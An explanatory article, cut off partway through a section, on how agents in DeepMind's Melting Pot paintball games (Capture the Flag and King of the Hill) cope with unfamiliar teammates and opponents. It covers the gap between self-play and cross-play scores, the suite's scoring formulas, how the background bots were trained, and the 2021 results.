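# Melting Pot's team games: how well learned teamwork holds up with unfamiliar teammates and opponents

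## Why agents that train together can fail with strangers

Melting Pot is a suite of tests for artificial agents that learn in groups. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, released it in 2021 and revised it in 2022. Researchers train a group of agents together in a small simulated game, then count the points those agents score in the same game with players they have never met. Two of the games, Capture the Flag and King of the Hill, are paintball matches between teams of four.

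Melting Pot tests agents with strangers because agents that work together almost perfectly after training often do badly with anyone else. Researchers had measured this problem well before 2021. A game with only two choices is enough to show why it happens.

### Learning from reward

These agents learn by trial and error, a method called reinforcement learning. At each step an agent receives an observation, such as the part of the map around its player, and takes an action. Sometimes it also gets a reward, a number that the designers attach to an outcome such as a captured flag. An episode is one play of the game from start to finish. The agent's policy is the rule that turns what it has seen into its next action. In Melting Pot the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts it so that actions that tended to bring reward become more likely.

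Learning is harder when several agents learn at once, because each agent's environment includes the others, which keep changing. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) sorts multi-agent games by how the players' rewards relate. In a cooperative game everybody gets the same reward, and in a zero-sum game one side loses whatever the other gains. A match between two teams combines these, with conflict between the teams and a common interest within each. Teammates who share a reward also can't tell from it which of them earned it. If one player carries the flag home while a teammate walks into a wall, both get the same reward.

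The agents also need partners to train with. The simplest method is self-play, in which agents play only with copies of themselves or with others from the same training run. It requires no human players, and it has produced programs that beat the best humans at Go and poker. Those games are competitive, though, and self-play is less reliable for teaching cooperation.

### The two-lane game

Suppose two teammates must each choose the left or right lane at the same moment. They score 1 if they take different lanes and 0 if they take the same one. Player one can go left and player two right, or the reverse, and the rules don't favour either arrangement.

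Let $p$ be the probability that player one goes left and $q$ the probability that player two goes right. Their expected score is

$$pq + (1-p)(1-q).$$

Before training, both probabilities and the score are about one half. Training then changes each player's probability in whichever direction raises the score. For player one, that direction depends on the slope of the score with respect to $p$, which is $2q-1$. If player two goes right slightly more than half the time, player one does better by going left more often, which in turn makes going right better for player two. A chance imbalance in the first episodes therefore grows until one arrangement is fixed. Every training run ends with a self-play score of 1.0, whichever arrangement the players settled on.

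Cross-play tests agents from different training runs together, such as player one from one run and player two from another. The new pair scores 1 if the two runs settled on the same arrangement, and 0 if they settled on opposite ones, because the players then choose the same lane every time. Swapping which run supplies which player doesn't change the score. Because both arrangements are equally likely, the average over many pairs is 0.5. Two players who choose lanes at random also average 0.5, so with a random stranger these fully trained agents do no better than they did before training.

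The standard measure of the problem, given in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues, 2026), is the average self-play score minus the average cross-play score. In the two-lane game, the gap is 1.0 − 0.5 = 0.5. A large gap means the agents rely on arbitrary conventions they formed in training.

This is called overfitting to co-players. A model overfits when it learns accidental patterns in its training data that do not hold elsewhere, and here the pattern is the partner's habit. In a slower version of the game, a player could watch where its partner was heading and take the other lane, which would work with any partner who commits early. But a player whose partner always goes right gains nothing by watching, so self-play never rewards this more adaptable policy.

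Some games have an option that strangers can settle on without prior agreement. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) describes a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers and score only if they pick the same one. Nine levers look alike and are worth 1.0, and the tenth is worth 0.9. Two strangers who each pick at random among the nine will match one time in nine, for an average of 0.11, so both should pull the tenth. Self-play agents in the experiment instead learned to agree on one of the 1.0 levers. They earned the full point in training but failed entirely with agents from other runs. The two-lane game has no option that stands out in this way, so strangers who must choose at the same moment cannot beat 0.5 on average unless something outside the game determines which lane each one takes.

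### How much agents lose in larger games

Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) made an early measurement of this problem in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*. They trained pairs of agents several times, changing only the random seed, the number that determines a program's random choices. They then paired agents from different training runs. In a laser tag game, where a player earns a point by hitting the other twice with a beam, pairs that had trained together scored a combined 30.44 points on a small map, while mixed pairs scored 20.03, a loss of 34%. On a larger map, where each player could see less of the game, the loss was 72%. In an apple-gathering game it was 0.3%, presumably because the players have little need to take account of each other.

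Laser tag is not a team game, and the measure adds up both players' points. The loss shows that the two policies had adapted to each other, which is not quite the same as a failure of teamwork.

The card game Hanabi is a clearer example. Its players share one score, up to 25, and cannot see their own cards, so they depend on each other's hints. Hu and colleagues trained twelve agents with one leading self-play method, varying the random seed and network architecture. The twelve agents averaged 23.97 points with their training partners but 2.52 when paired with one another. In one mismatched pair, an agent gave a colour hint to mean "discard your first card", and its partner took it to mean "play your second card".

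The problem persists in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026). In its foraging task, which resembles the two-lane game, two agents earn a reward only if both go to the same one of two goals and stay there. Agents trained by self-play with the goals in many different places coped well with new goal locations but did worse with new partners, so varying the map did not prevent private conventions. When the goal locations and partner were both new, these agents scored about half as much as agents that had also trained with a varied set of partners.

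How narrow the agents become depends on how they train. In *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) changed one common setting, a bonus that agents receive during training for keeping their actions random. They proved that, for an idealised form of learning, a large enough bonus leads every run to the same policy. In Hanabi, an otherwise ordinary training method with a high bonus brought cross-play scores close to self-play scores and beat specialised methods designed for this purpose. But in another cooperative game, Yokai, a bonus large enough to make the runs agree left the agents playing extremely badly. In the two-lane game, a large bonus would also make all runs agree, but only by keeping every player choosing lanes by coin toss.

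Most of these studies create strangers by running the same training program again with a new random seed, which may make them too similar to the agents' usual partners. Wolski and colleagues tested this by building eleven working versions of one training method, differing in details that separate engineering teams might choose differently. Pairs from the same version averaged 4.89, and pairs from different versions averaged 4.85. The small difference suggests that new seeds are not too mild a test, at least for this method in one game, Yokai. A human, or a bot trained by another method, could still be less familiar than any of the strangers tested.

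### Why self-play scores are always zero in a team contest

In cooperative games, self-play scores overstate how well agents play with strangers, and in zero-sum team games they can't be used to measure skill because one team's gains cancel the other's losses.

Suppose that in a match of four against four each winner receives $r$ and each loser $-r$. If all eight players come from the same training run, the average reward per player is

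$$\frac{4r - 4r}{8} = 0.$$

The average score across all eight players is zero in every episode and at every stage of training, whether they are experts or beginners who wander about without touching a flag. One team's average doesn't measure skill either. When both teams come from the same pool of agents and the map favours neither side, each team wins as often as it loses, so its average also settles at zero.

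*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), a study in which teams of agents learned hide-and-seek, also notes that reward alone cannot show whether competing agents are improving evenly or have stopped improving. It mentions rating systems such as Elo, which comes from chess and ranks players by their results against others in a pool. These ratings still require comparisons from outside the current match, if only with older versions of the same agents.

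When outsiders play on the other team, the average leaves out their scores, so gains and losses no longer cancel. A good team then scores above zero and a bad one below. The score still depends on who the outsiders are, so a team can score high just because its opponents are weak.

### Tests with strangers, 2010 to 2020

Stone, Kaminka and colleagues (2010), in *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams*, gave the name "ad hoc teamwork" to cooperation with unfamiliar teammates without prior practice or agreement. They compared it to a pick-up soccer game, in which a good player fits in with people they have never met. To compare two candidates, they proposed removing a random member from a competent team, putting one candidate in the empty place and measuring how well the team does, then repeating the test with the other candidate.

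In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) trained 30 agents together on a version of Capture the Flag in the video game Quake III Arena. Each match drew teammates and opponents from the whole group and used a newly generated map. The researchers then ran a tournament on unseen maps with players held out of training, including humans, the game's scripted bots and weaker agents, as both teammates and opponents. A pair of the trained agents captured on average 16 more flags per game than a pair of humans.

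In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) studied a purely cooperative game based on *Overcooked*, in which two cooks make and deliver soup. Self-play agents did very well when paired with copies of themselves, but far worse with a model that imitated human play. In one kitchen, they had learned to use only the upper of two pots, and they stood waiting beside it while their partner filled the lower one. A study with 60 people found a similar but weaker effect, perhaps because people worked out the agents' habits and adjusted.

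Hu and colleagues added cross-play as an easy first check. They reasoned that if agents cannot coordinate with partners from another run of the same training, they are unlikely to coordinate with humans. They also defined zero-shot coordination, a narrower task than ad hoc teamwork. Agents get no time to learn about their partner during play, but they may assume that the partner has also prepared to meet strangers. The paper's training method, other-play, has each agent practise with partners that break ties differently, and it raised the Hanabi cross-play score from 2.52 to 15.32.

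### Unfamiliar opponents and unfamiliar teammates

In *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) included some tests in which a team that trained together meets unfamiliar opponents, and others in which agents play with unfamiliar teammates. The two kinds of test require different skills, and there is reason to expect different results.

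Carroll and colleagues use two small decision trees to explain why agents that train together can fail with unfamiliar partners. In the competitive tree, the program plans for its opponent's best reply and expects 3 points, but the human makes a mistake and the program gets 7. In the cooperative tree, the program assumes its partner will make the best choice and expects 8 points, but the human makes a mistake and both get 1. Unexpected behavior from an opponent can only help a program that has planned for the worst, but from a teammate it can leave both players with less than the program expected.

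The reassuring half of that argument depends on the agents having prepared for the worst. Self-play in a complicated game doesn't guarantee this, and a team may have weaknesses that its training opponents never found. Still, a team that stays together keeps its conventions when the opponents change, while an agent that joins unfamiliar teammates loses them. In the two-lane game, a team facing new opponents still sends player one left and player two right.

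An agent's success with unfamiliar teammates is harder to interpret than its failure. In their tournament, Jaderberg and colleagues saw humans beat a pair of agents only when the human had an agent as a teammate, and they took this as a sign that the agents could cooperate with strangers. This is weak evidence, because the mixed pairs had only a 5% chance of winning. All-human pairs could also win. In a separate study, two professional games testers who practised for twelve hours against one fixed pair of agents won 25% of their games. Carroll and colleagues suggested that mixed teams may have done well in Capture the Flag mainly because of the agent's individual ability, rather than its coordination with the human. An agent that aims well and reacts in a quarter of a second will help almost any team, even if it ignores its teammates.

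## The 2021 release: how a team test is built

Researchers can test an image classifier on labelled pictures kept out of its training, but each new test of a reinforcement learning agent requires a new environment. Leibo and colleagues compare building one to designing a computer game. Their solution is to create new tests by keeping the same game and changing the co-players, which a training program can produce with little human labour.

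DeepMind released 21 games and more than 85 tests, according to its July 2021 announcement, *Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021). The paper illustrates their purpose with self-driving cars. A manufacturer can't know whether its cars will be a small minority among human drivers and rival makes or will dominate the road, so the cars have to cope with both.

### From substrate to scenario

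Melting Pot calls the map, objects and rules of a game its substrate. The agents under test are the focal population. The background population consists of bots that DeepMind trained beforehand and kept out of the focal agents' training. A scenario is one test, in which background bots fill some of a substrate's player slots and focal agents fill the rest.

Researchers first train their agents on the substrate, for as long as they like and by almost any method. They may let each agent see its co-players' observations and rewards during training, but this information isn't available in the test, so an agent that comes to rely on it will do badly. The agents aren't given the rules and have to learn what brings reward by playing.

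The researchers then stop training the agents and place them in the scenarios. The agents are not allowed to train on a scenario or with its bots. Because the map and rules are familiar, a poor score should reflect trouble with the new players, provided the agents learned to play the game at all.

Agents' neural networks do not change during the test, but the agents can still adjust to the other players. A policy takes in everything the agent has seen and done since the episode began, and DeepMind's agents had a memory component for this purpose. An agent could, for example, notice early on that its teammates were all heading for the enemy base and go with them. But Leibo and colleagues note that agents can do well only if self-play has explored behaviour similar to that of the background bots.

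### The score

The main score is the focal per-capita return, the average total reward of the focal players in an episode. Slightly condensed, the formula is

$$\bar R(f \mid \mathcal M, \mathbf c, g) \;=\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i \; \mathbb E\big[\,R_i(\boldsymbol\pi \mid \mathcal M)\,\big].$$

- $\mathcal M$ is the substrate and $N$ its number of players, which is eight in paintball.
- $\mathbf c = (c_1, \dots, c_N)$ records who plays where: $c_i$ is 1 if a focal agent has slot $i$ and 0 if a bot has it.
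- $m$ is the number of focal players, and so the number of ones in $\mathbf c$.
- $f$ is the focal population and $g$ the background population. Each is a pool of policies with a probability of drawing each one.
- $\boldsymbol\pi = (\pi_1, \dots, \pi_N)$ is the line-up for an episode. The policy $\pi_i$ comes from $f$ if $c_i = 1$ and from $g$ if $c_i = 0$.
- $R_i$ is the total reward that player $i$ can expect in an episode with that line-up, and $\mathbb E$ is the average over all the line-ups that the draws can produce.

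Multiplying by $c_i$ removes the bots' rewards from the sum. Suppose four focal agents play King of the Hill against four bots, so $\mathbf c = (1,1,1,1,0,0,0,0)$ and $m = 4$. Each player gains 1 for every frame (one step of the game) its team holds the hill and loses 1 for every frame the other team holds it. If the focal team holds it for 300 frames and the bots for 500, each focal player ends with −200, so the score is −200.

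If one focal agent joins three bots against four others, then $m = 1$ and the score is that agent's own return. But teammates always receive the same reward in these games, so the three bots on its team get the same return, and the score measures how well all four did together.

Leibo and colleagues call a scenario "resident" when focal players outnumber bots and "visitor" when bots outnumber focal players. A scenario with equal numbers is half-and-half. Resident scenarios usually test whether a group's way of cooperating still works when a few strangers join. Many visitor scenarios test whether a newcomer can pick up the majority's habits. The paintball games have only half-and-half scenarios, with four focal players against four bots, and visitor scenarios, with one focal player among seven bots.

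Most of the other games also have a "universalization" test, which fills every slot with copies of a single policy to see what would happen if everyone behaved that way. This test would be useless in paintball because the average reward across all eight players is always zero.

### Why the test draws each player separately

In DeepMind's own experiments, the focal population for an eight-player game was a pool of eight agents that had trained together. The test fills each focal slot with a fresh draw from the whole pool, regardless of who already has the other slots. The same agent can therefore play two or more positions on one team. For a team of four, the chance of drawing four different agents is

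$$\frac{8 \cdot 7 \cdot 6 \cdot 5}{8^4} \approx 0.41,$$

so most teams contain at least one duplicate. Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2022), in *Melting Pot 2.0*, describe the same procedure for the revised suite and point out the contrast with training, where no agent fills more than one slot in an episode.

Separate draws penalise any group with a fixed division of labour. In the two-lane game, for example, a pool of two might contain one agent that always goes left and one that always goes right. Together they score 1 every time. With separate draws, a quarter of the pairs are two left-goers and a quarter are two right-goers, so the average falls to 0.5.

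The designers intended this penalty. They wanted to reward generalists, because a group that needs particular members in particular jobs is fragile. Agents may still divide the work in a scenario, but they have to do so during play by watching what the others do. If a game needs specialists, the pool should contain several agents that can do each job.

Scores can depend heavily on such specialisation. In the game Chemistry: Metabolic Cycles, players carry molecules to keep two food-producing chains of reactions running. Leibo and colleagues report that agents trained with OPRE, a method designed for games with several learners, averaged 237.9 in self-play but only 1.5 when copies of one agent filled every slot. This universalization test is harsher than drawing each agent separately, which usually produces a mixture, and the same OPRE agents did well in the game's ordinary scenarios.

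Paintball agents probably had less opportunity to specialise, because each agent took a randomly chosen slot in every training episode and could have any of 35 different sets of three teammates. A "familiar" team in the paintball tests therefore consists of agents that trained in the same pool, but not always on the same team.

### The rules of paintball

Both paintball games pit a red team of four against a blue team of four for 1,000 frames. A player can move in four directions, turn left or right, or fire a beam that paints the floor in its team's colour and damages opponents but not teammates.

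Players have 2 points of health by default. They can have up to 3 on floor of their own team's colour, but drop to 1 on the other team's colour. Lost health returns at random at a rate of 0.05 per frame, or about one point every 20 frames. A player whose health reaches 0 leaves the game and later re-enters at its team's base.

Paint also blocks movement, because players cannot walk over the other team's colour. If an opponent paints the square under a player, that player is stuck until it repaints that square and the one in front. In practice this delays the player by a single frame, which can decide a chase. A team that paints well creates safe routes for itself and obstacles for its opponents, and has an advantage in any shoot-out along the way.

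Each player sees only part of the map, a window of 11 by 11 squares that extends nine rows ahead, one row behind and five columns to either side. The agent receives this view as an image of 88 by 88 pixels. *Paintball*, the documentation of a later reimplementation of the two games, gives the size of the whole-map image as 184 by 184 pixels, or 23 by 23 squares at the same scale. If the original maps were that size, a player could see less than a quarter of the map. Players also cannot send messages, so teammates can coordinate only through what they see.

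In Capture the Flag, a team scores by carrying the opposing flag to its own flag, which has to be at its base. A player can return its own team's flag to base by touching it on the ground. Tiles around the edge of the map and in its centre show which teams can currently score. They are red or blue if only that team's flag is at its base, and purple if both flags are. Players can use the tiles to learn something about parts of the map they can't see. A team that sends everyone forward risks a deadlock, because when each side has taken the other's flag, neither can score until it recovers its own.

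In King of the Hill, the teams fight over a region in the centre of the map. A team controls this hill while at least 80% of it is in that team's colour, and the indicator tiles turn purple when neither team has control. Control is much easier to break than to win, because repainting just over 20% of the hill is always enough to end the opponents' control.

Each member of the team in control gets a reward of 1 per frame. The 2021 paper does not state what the other team loses, but teams that act at random average about −990 over 1,000 frames, which suggests a penalty of 1 per frame. *Paintball* gives the rewards as +1 and −1 per step for the hill, and +1 and −1 per capture in Capture the Flag. The reimplementation also has destructible walls and a second type of zap, neither of which is in the 2021 rules, so it may not match the original in every respect.

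### How DeepMind made the bots

A paintball scenario needs bots that play competently and, ideally, in a recognisable style. DeepMind made the bots for its background populations in three stages. Designers first decided how a bot should behave and chose training rewards to encourage that behaviour. They then trained the bot with those rewards. Finally, they watched it play 10 to 30 episodes with other bots, usually a mix of ones it had trained with and ones it hadn't, and rejected it if it didn't behave as they wanted.

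The bots' rewards could depend on any event in the game, such as one player zapping another. This made their task much easier than the focal agents' task, since focal agents had to learn from only the image and the game's final reward. If no single reward would produce the right behaviour, the designers trained a network to carry out several simple behaviours and wrote a short script to switch between them. For Clean Up, a game about keeping a river free of pollution, they used this method to make a bot that cleans only if other players are cleaning.

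DeepMind trained the paintball bots without a script, using two general-purpose learning algorithms: A3C, a well-established method, and V-MPO, a newer one that was then among the best on many single-player tasks.

Capture the Flag presents beginners with a difficulty that Agapiou and colleagues describe: players who act at random rarely capture a flag. They therefore get almost no reward to learn from. DeepMind gave its bots shaped rewards, extra rewards for intermediate acts that don't count in the test:

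| Event | Reward in the bots' training |
|---|---|
| Zapping an opponent | 1 |
| Zapping the opponent who carries the flag | 2 |
| Returning the team's own dropped flag | 3 |
| Picking up the opposing flag | 5 |
| Capturing the opposing flag | 25 |
| Conceding a capture | −25 |

A beginner can earn the small rewards by accident, and several of them are for steps toward a capture. A capture is worth as much as 25 ordinary zaps, so a bot that only zaps opponents misses a lot of reward.

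Players can learn King of the Hill without such help, because even clumsy ones sometimes paint enough of the hill to earn some reward. DeepMind trained some of the game's bots on the ordinary reward, and these spend most of their time near the hill. It trained the others on a reward called "zap while in control", which gave a bot 1 point for knocking an opponent out of the game while its own team held the hill, and nothing for just holding the hill.

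With V-MPO, this reward produced bots that wait in the opposing base and shoot players as they re-enter the game, a tactic known as spawn camping. The reward would encourage this because once a team has the hill, further reward depends on finding opponents to shoot, and opponents keep re-entering at their base. The tactic also works under the ordinary rules, since opponents who never leave their base can't repaint the hill. DeepMind thus obtained two styles of play from one set of rules, and they call for quite different responses.

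### Testing a skill that no agent has yet

Training the bots with reinforcement learning would seem to limit the tests to skills that this method can already produce. The designers ran into this problem with a harvesting game, Commons Harvest: Partnership, and found an ingenious solution.

Players in this game eat apples, which grow back only if other apples remain nearby. An eaten apple has a 2.5% chance per step of regrowing if at least three others are close to it, and a 0.1% chance if there is just one. If players strip a patch bare, it is lost for the rest of the episode. Earlier work had shown that selfish agents in an open field strip the patches, since another player may take any apple they leave. It had also shown that an agent alone in a walled room with one entrance learns to keep intruders out, and then harvests sparingly because the later apples will be its own.

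In the Partnership version, each room has two entrances, so it takes two players to defend it. Each has to trust the other to guard one entrance and to leave enough apples. Preliminary work had shown that the learning agents of the time seldom acquired this kind of trust, so the designers had no trustworthy partner to put in the test.

Melting Pot's designers trained bots to act like reliable partners by placing invisible tiles down the middle of each room and penalising the bots for crossing them. The bots learned to treat the line of tiles as a wall, so for them the shared room became two private ones with an entrance each, a problem that ordinary agents could already solve. Each bot guards one entrance and takes apples only from its own side. To a focal agent in the other half, it looks like a reliable partner, although it has learned nothing about trust.

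DeepMind put these "good partner" bots into three scenarios: eight bots with eight focal agents, four bots with twelve focal agents, and twelve bots with four focal agents. The more bots there are, the more a focal agent has to cooperate with strangers.

The method depends on the designers knowing what good behaviour looks like and finding a simple reward that produces it on a particular map. The resulting bot is also rather rigid, so a focal agent that tried to divide the room differently probably couldn't get it to adapt. Such a bot may be enough to test whether agents can recognise and use a reliable partner.

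### The ten paintball scenarios

The 2021 release has four scenarios for Capture the Flag and six for King of the Hill. In half of them, a whole focal team plays against a team of bots. In the other half, a lone focal agent joins three bots against four other bots from the same background population. The last column of the table gives the response Leibo and colleagues recommend, where they describe one in any detail.

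| Game | Focal players | Bots | Recommended response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture the Flag | Team of four | A3C, shaped rewards | None beyond good teamwork |
| Capture the Flag | Team of four | V-MPO, shaped rewards | None beyond good teamwork |
| Capture the Flag | One, with three bots | A3C, shaped rewards | Coordinate with the new teammates |
| Capture the Flag | One, with three bots | V-MPO, shaped rewards | Coordinate with the new teammates |
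| King of the Hill | Team of four | V-MPO, ordinary reward (stay near the hill) | None specified |
| King of the Hill | Team of four | A3C, "zap while in control" | None specified |
| King of the Hill | Team of four | V-MPO, "zap while in control" (spawn camping) | Slip past the ambush and run straight to the hill, so that the bots have to come back and defend it in disorder |
| King of the Hill | One, with three bots | V-MPO, ordinary reward (stay near the hill) | Stay near the hill and guard the entrance that teammates cover least |
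| King of the Hill | One, with three bots | A3C, "zap while in control" | None specified |
| King of the Hill | One, with three bots | V-MPO, "zap while in control" (spawn camping) | Follow teammates to the opposing base and block the escape routes on the side with fewer of them |

These recommendations are the judgements of the designers, who did not measure whether agents that followed them would score best. They still show what the scenarios are meant to require. In King of the Hill, the advice is for a lone agent to stay at the hill with one group of teammates and leave it for the enemy base with another. The map and rules are the same in both cases, so the agent can only work out which to do from the other players' behaviour.

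In both cases it should also watch its teammates and go where there are fewest of them, as in the slower version of the two-lane game. That isn't easy with an 11-by-11 view, because a teammate at another entrance may well be out of sight.

When focal agents fill a whole team, they only have to figure out their opponents. Against spawn campers, the recommended plan also depends on speed and on surviving the first few seconds, which both have little to do with teamwork.

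The lone-agent scenarios are close to the comparison that Stone and colleagues proposed in 2010, in which a newcomer takes one place in a competent team. Both sides have the same rules and draw their bots from the same background population, so if a fourth bot took the focal agent's place, the teams would be evenly matched and the average score would be zero. A lone agent that scores above zero is therefore more useful to its team than the bot it replaced.

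## The 2021 results: random-level play in one game, one strong learner in the other

DeepMind tested agents from three learning algorithms on the suite, and the results differed greatly between the two paintball games. In Capture the Flag, agents from all three algorithms scored about the same as players acting at random. In King of the Hill, two of the three did almost as badly, while the third drew with one team of bots and beat another by a wide margin.

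Most of the poor scores are weak evidence that learned teamwork fails among unfamiliar players, because the agents had probably learned very little teamwork.

### The experiment

All three algorithms trained neural networks of the same basic design, but they differ in how they learn:

- A3C has the network predict how much reward is coming, and makes an action more likely if it leads to more reward than predicted.
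- V-MPO uses the same network with a different learning rule, which limits how far the policy can move in one update. It also has an extra layer, PopArt, that keeps the reward predictions on a steady scale.
- OPRE first chooses one of 16 broad options and then picks actions to suit it. During training, its reward predictions can also draw on what the other players see.

Leibo and colleagues trained each algorithm once on each game. Each agent trained for a billion steps, or a million matches in paintball. The researchers took the algorithms' settings from the original publications and did not tune them for Melting Pot.

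One run per game is a weak basis for comparing algorithms, since another random seed could have produced quite different agents. The raw scores also have no measure of spread. Differences of hundreds of points are probably real, but small ones may be due to chance.

The researchers also tested two agents that should give a rough lower and upper bound on each score. One acts at random. The other, the exploiter, is an A3C agent that trains directly on a single test scenario, which ordinary agents may not do. It trains for up to a billion steps and gets only the game's own reward.

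### Capture the Flag

The table gives the focal per-capita return in each of the four tests.

| Focal players | Bots | A3C | OPRE | V-MPO | Exploiter | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team of four | A3C | −12.8 | −12.8 | −12.3 | −1.8 | −12.9 |
| Team of four | V-MPO | −14.4 | −14.3 | −14.6 | −2.6 | −14.2 |
| One, with three bots | A3C | −3.8 | −3.7 | −4.1 | 5.7 | −3.8 |
| One, with three bots | V-MPO | −3.8 | −3.6 | −4.2 | 5.5 | −3.6 |

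If a capture is worth 1 point to each player, as in the reimplementation that *Paintball* documents, the A3C bots captured about 13 more flags per match than any of the trained teams, or roughly one extra flag every 80 frames. They beat a team of random players by the same margin.

No trained agent scored more than 0.6 points above or below random play in any test. V-MPO's team did slightly better than random players against the A3C bots and slightly worse against the V-MPO bots. The lone V-MPO agents did slightly worse than random in both of their tests. These differences aren't worth explaining because they come from only one training run.

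The exploiters did far better than the ordinary agents, which made no difference to their side's results. A lone exploiter put its side more than five points ahead when the other seven players were all bots from one population, so a good fourth player could make a large difference.

### King of the Hill

| Focal players | Bots | A3C | OPRE | V-MPO | Exploiter | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
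| Team of four | V-MPO, stay near the hill | −969.5 | −978.2 | −3.2 | −990.4 | −990.4 |
| Team of four | A3C, "zap while in control" | −895.0 | −942.4 | 627.8 | −991.1 | −990.6 |
| Team of four | V-MPO, spawn camping | −976.5 | −987.6 | −155.9 | −990.6 | −990.6 |
| One, with three bots | V-MPO, stay near the hill | −535.4 | −547.7 | −55.4 | −607.9 | −603.8 |
| One, with three bots | A3C, "zap while in control" | −44.6 | −12.2 | 402.4 | −105.6 | −144.8 |
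| One, with three bots | V-MPO, spawn camping | −598.7 | −630.7 | −38.9 | −661.4 | −652.5 |

A team can lose at most 1,000 points, one for each frame, so a score of −990 means the bots held the hill for all but about ten frames, presumably the first ten. The A3C and OPRE teams did little better against any of the bots.

V-MPO's team lost by 156 points to the spawn campers and by 3 to the bots that stay near the hill, but beat the A3C bots by 628. If one team or the other held the hill in every frame, that last margin means V-MPO's team held it for 814 frames and the A3C bots for 186.

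None of this was visible in the self-play scores, which are necessarily 0.0 in both paintball games. Against the same opponents, the scores of V-MPO's team and A3C's team differed by nearly a thousand points.

The exploiters should have set the upper bound, but they were useless here. Leibo and colleagues attribute this to the strength of the bots. A beginner that faces experts from its first match loses whatever it tries, so it can't tell better actions from worse ones. In self-play, the opponents start out as weak as the learner and improve along with it.

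This explanation makes sense for the team tests, where a beginner's score stays near −990, but it works less well for the lone exploiter that joined three A3C bots. Even a random player's side lost that match by only 145, so the hill presumably changed hands often enough for an agent to learn something. The exploiter still scored −106, well behind the ordinary OPRE agents at −12. The exploiters also used A3C, so they may have had the same trouble with this game as the other A3C agents.

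That trouble may have a rather dull cause. The agents discount future rewards, so that a reward $t$ frames away counts for only $0.99^t$ of its value. A team that expects to hold the hill indefinitely therefore predicts a total of

$$1 + 0.99 + 0.99^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-0.99} = 100,$$

while a single captured flag is worth about 1. An algorithm with the same settings for every game has to cope with both scales. V-MPO had the PopArt layer to handle this in 2021, and the other two did not. Agapiou and colleagues, who added the layer to A3C and OPRE for the 2022 tests and saw A3C overtake V-MPO, think it probably explains V-MPO's earlier lead across the suite. If so, the huge gap between the algorithms in King of the Hill may have had little to do with how well they learn to cooperate.

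### How the performance score hides the result

Games in the suite have very different scales, so Leibo and colleagues also rescale each return $R$ into a performance score:

$$\frac{R - R_{\text{worst}}}{R_{\text{best}} - R_{\text{worst}}}.$$

In each scenario, the worst agent scores 0 and the best scores 1, with the exploiter and the random agent included. V-MPO had the highest return in all six King of the Hill tests, so it scores 1 in each, including its near-draw with the first team of bots, its easy win over the second and its defeat by the third.

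In Capture the Flag, V-MPO had the lowest return in three of the four tests, so it scored 0 on those, below random play. The differences in raw return are too small to be meaningful.

The overall ranking, which also uses the rescaled scores, had V-MPO first, OPRE second and A3C third. The three did about equally well in games that mix cooperation and competition, but V-MPO scored higher than the others in competitive games such as King of the Hill. Leibo and colleagues warn that such a ranking depends on how much each scenario counts, and describe their own evaluation as simple.

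### What one teammate is worth

The lone-agent scores are easier to interpret as the effect of replacing a bot with the newcomer. With a fourth bot in the newcomer's place, the expected score would be 0, so any score below 0 is what the team loses by having the newcomer instead.

With the V-MPO bots that stay near the hill, a random player lowers its team's score by 604 points. If one team or the other always held the hill, that drop would take the team from an even split of 500 frames each to holding the hill for 198 frames against its opponents' 802. In the same position, an A3C agent lowers the score by 535 points, an OPRE agent by 548 and a V-MPO agent by only 55.

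In Capture the Flag, replacing a bot with a random player loses the team 3.8 points among A3C bots and 3.6 among V-MPO bots. Using a trained agent instead loses it between 3.6 and 4.2 points. An exploiter in the same place gains the team 5.7 points among A3C bots and 5.5 among V-MPO bots.

How much a bad teammate hurts a team depends on the game. In Capture the Flag, one random player lowers the A3C bots' score by 3.8 points and a whole team of random players loses by 12.9, so each player accounts for roughly a quarter of the loss. In King of the Hill, the first random player lowers the score by 604 points, and replacing the other three bots as well lowers it by only 387 more. A team of three good players and one random player already loses the hill most of the time, so its score can't fall much further.

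An agent's score also depends on the bots it plays with. The A3C bots in King of the Hill lose only 145 points when a random player replaces one of them, so they seem to benefit little from a fourth teammate. This is why the OPRE agent's score of −12 with these bots looks so good, even though a team of four OPRE agents lost to the same bots by 942.

A lone agent's score therefore means little without the random player's score for comparison. In Collaborative Cooking: Passable, another game in the suite, the bots did almost all of the cooking, so a random player who joined three competent bots scored 247.8, while the best trained agent scored 252.7 and the exploiter 268.0.

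One way to allow for this is to ask how much of the gap between a random player and a bot each agent closed. For an agent with return $R$, the share is

$$1 - \frac{R}{R_{\text{random}}},$$

which is 0% for random play and 100% for an agent, or a team of agents, exactly as good as the bots. In King of the Hill it comes to the following.

| Bots | A3C team | A3C alone | OPRE team | OPRE alone | V-MPO team | V-MPO alone |
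|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-MPO, stay near the hill | 2% | 11% | 1% | 9% | 100% | 91% |
| A3C, "zap while in control" | 10% | 69% | 5% | 92% | 163% | 378% |
| V-MPO, spawn camping | 1% | 8% | 0% | 3% | 84% | 94% |

The middle row makes the lone agents look more successful than they were, because the gap they had to close was so small. But the table shows no sign that the agents did systematically worse with unfamiliar teammates. V-MPO agents did well in both kinds of test, while A3C and OPRE agents did poorly in both, except alongside the A3C bots.

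### Failure to learn or failure to generalise?

A test can show that teamwork does not generalise only if the agents worked well together in training and then did worse with strangers. In a cooperative game, the self-play score shows whether they worked well together in training. Every group of agents scored 0 in self-play in Collaborative Cooking, so they never learned to cook together, and their scores with strangers can't count as a loss of teamwork. Paintball's self-play scores can't show whether teammates learned to work together, so other evidence is needed.

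For Capture the Flag, there is quite a lot of it, and it points to a failure to learn.

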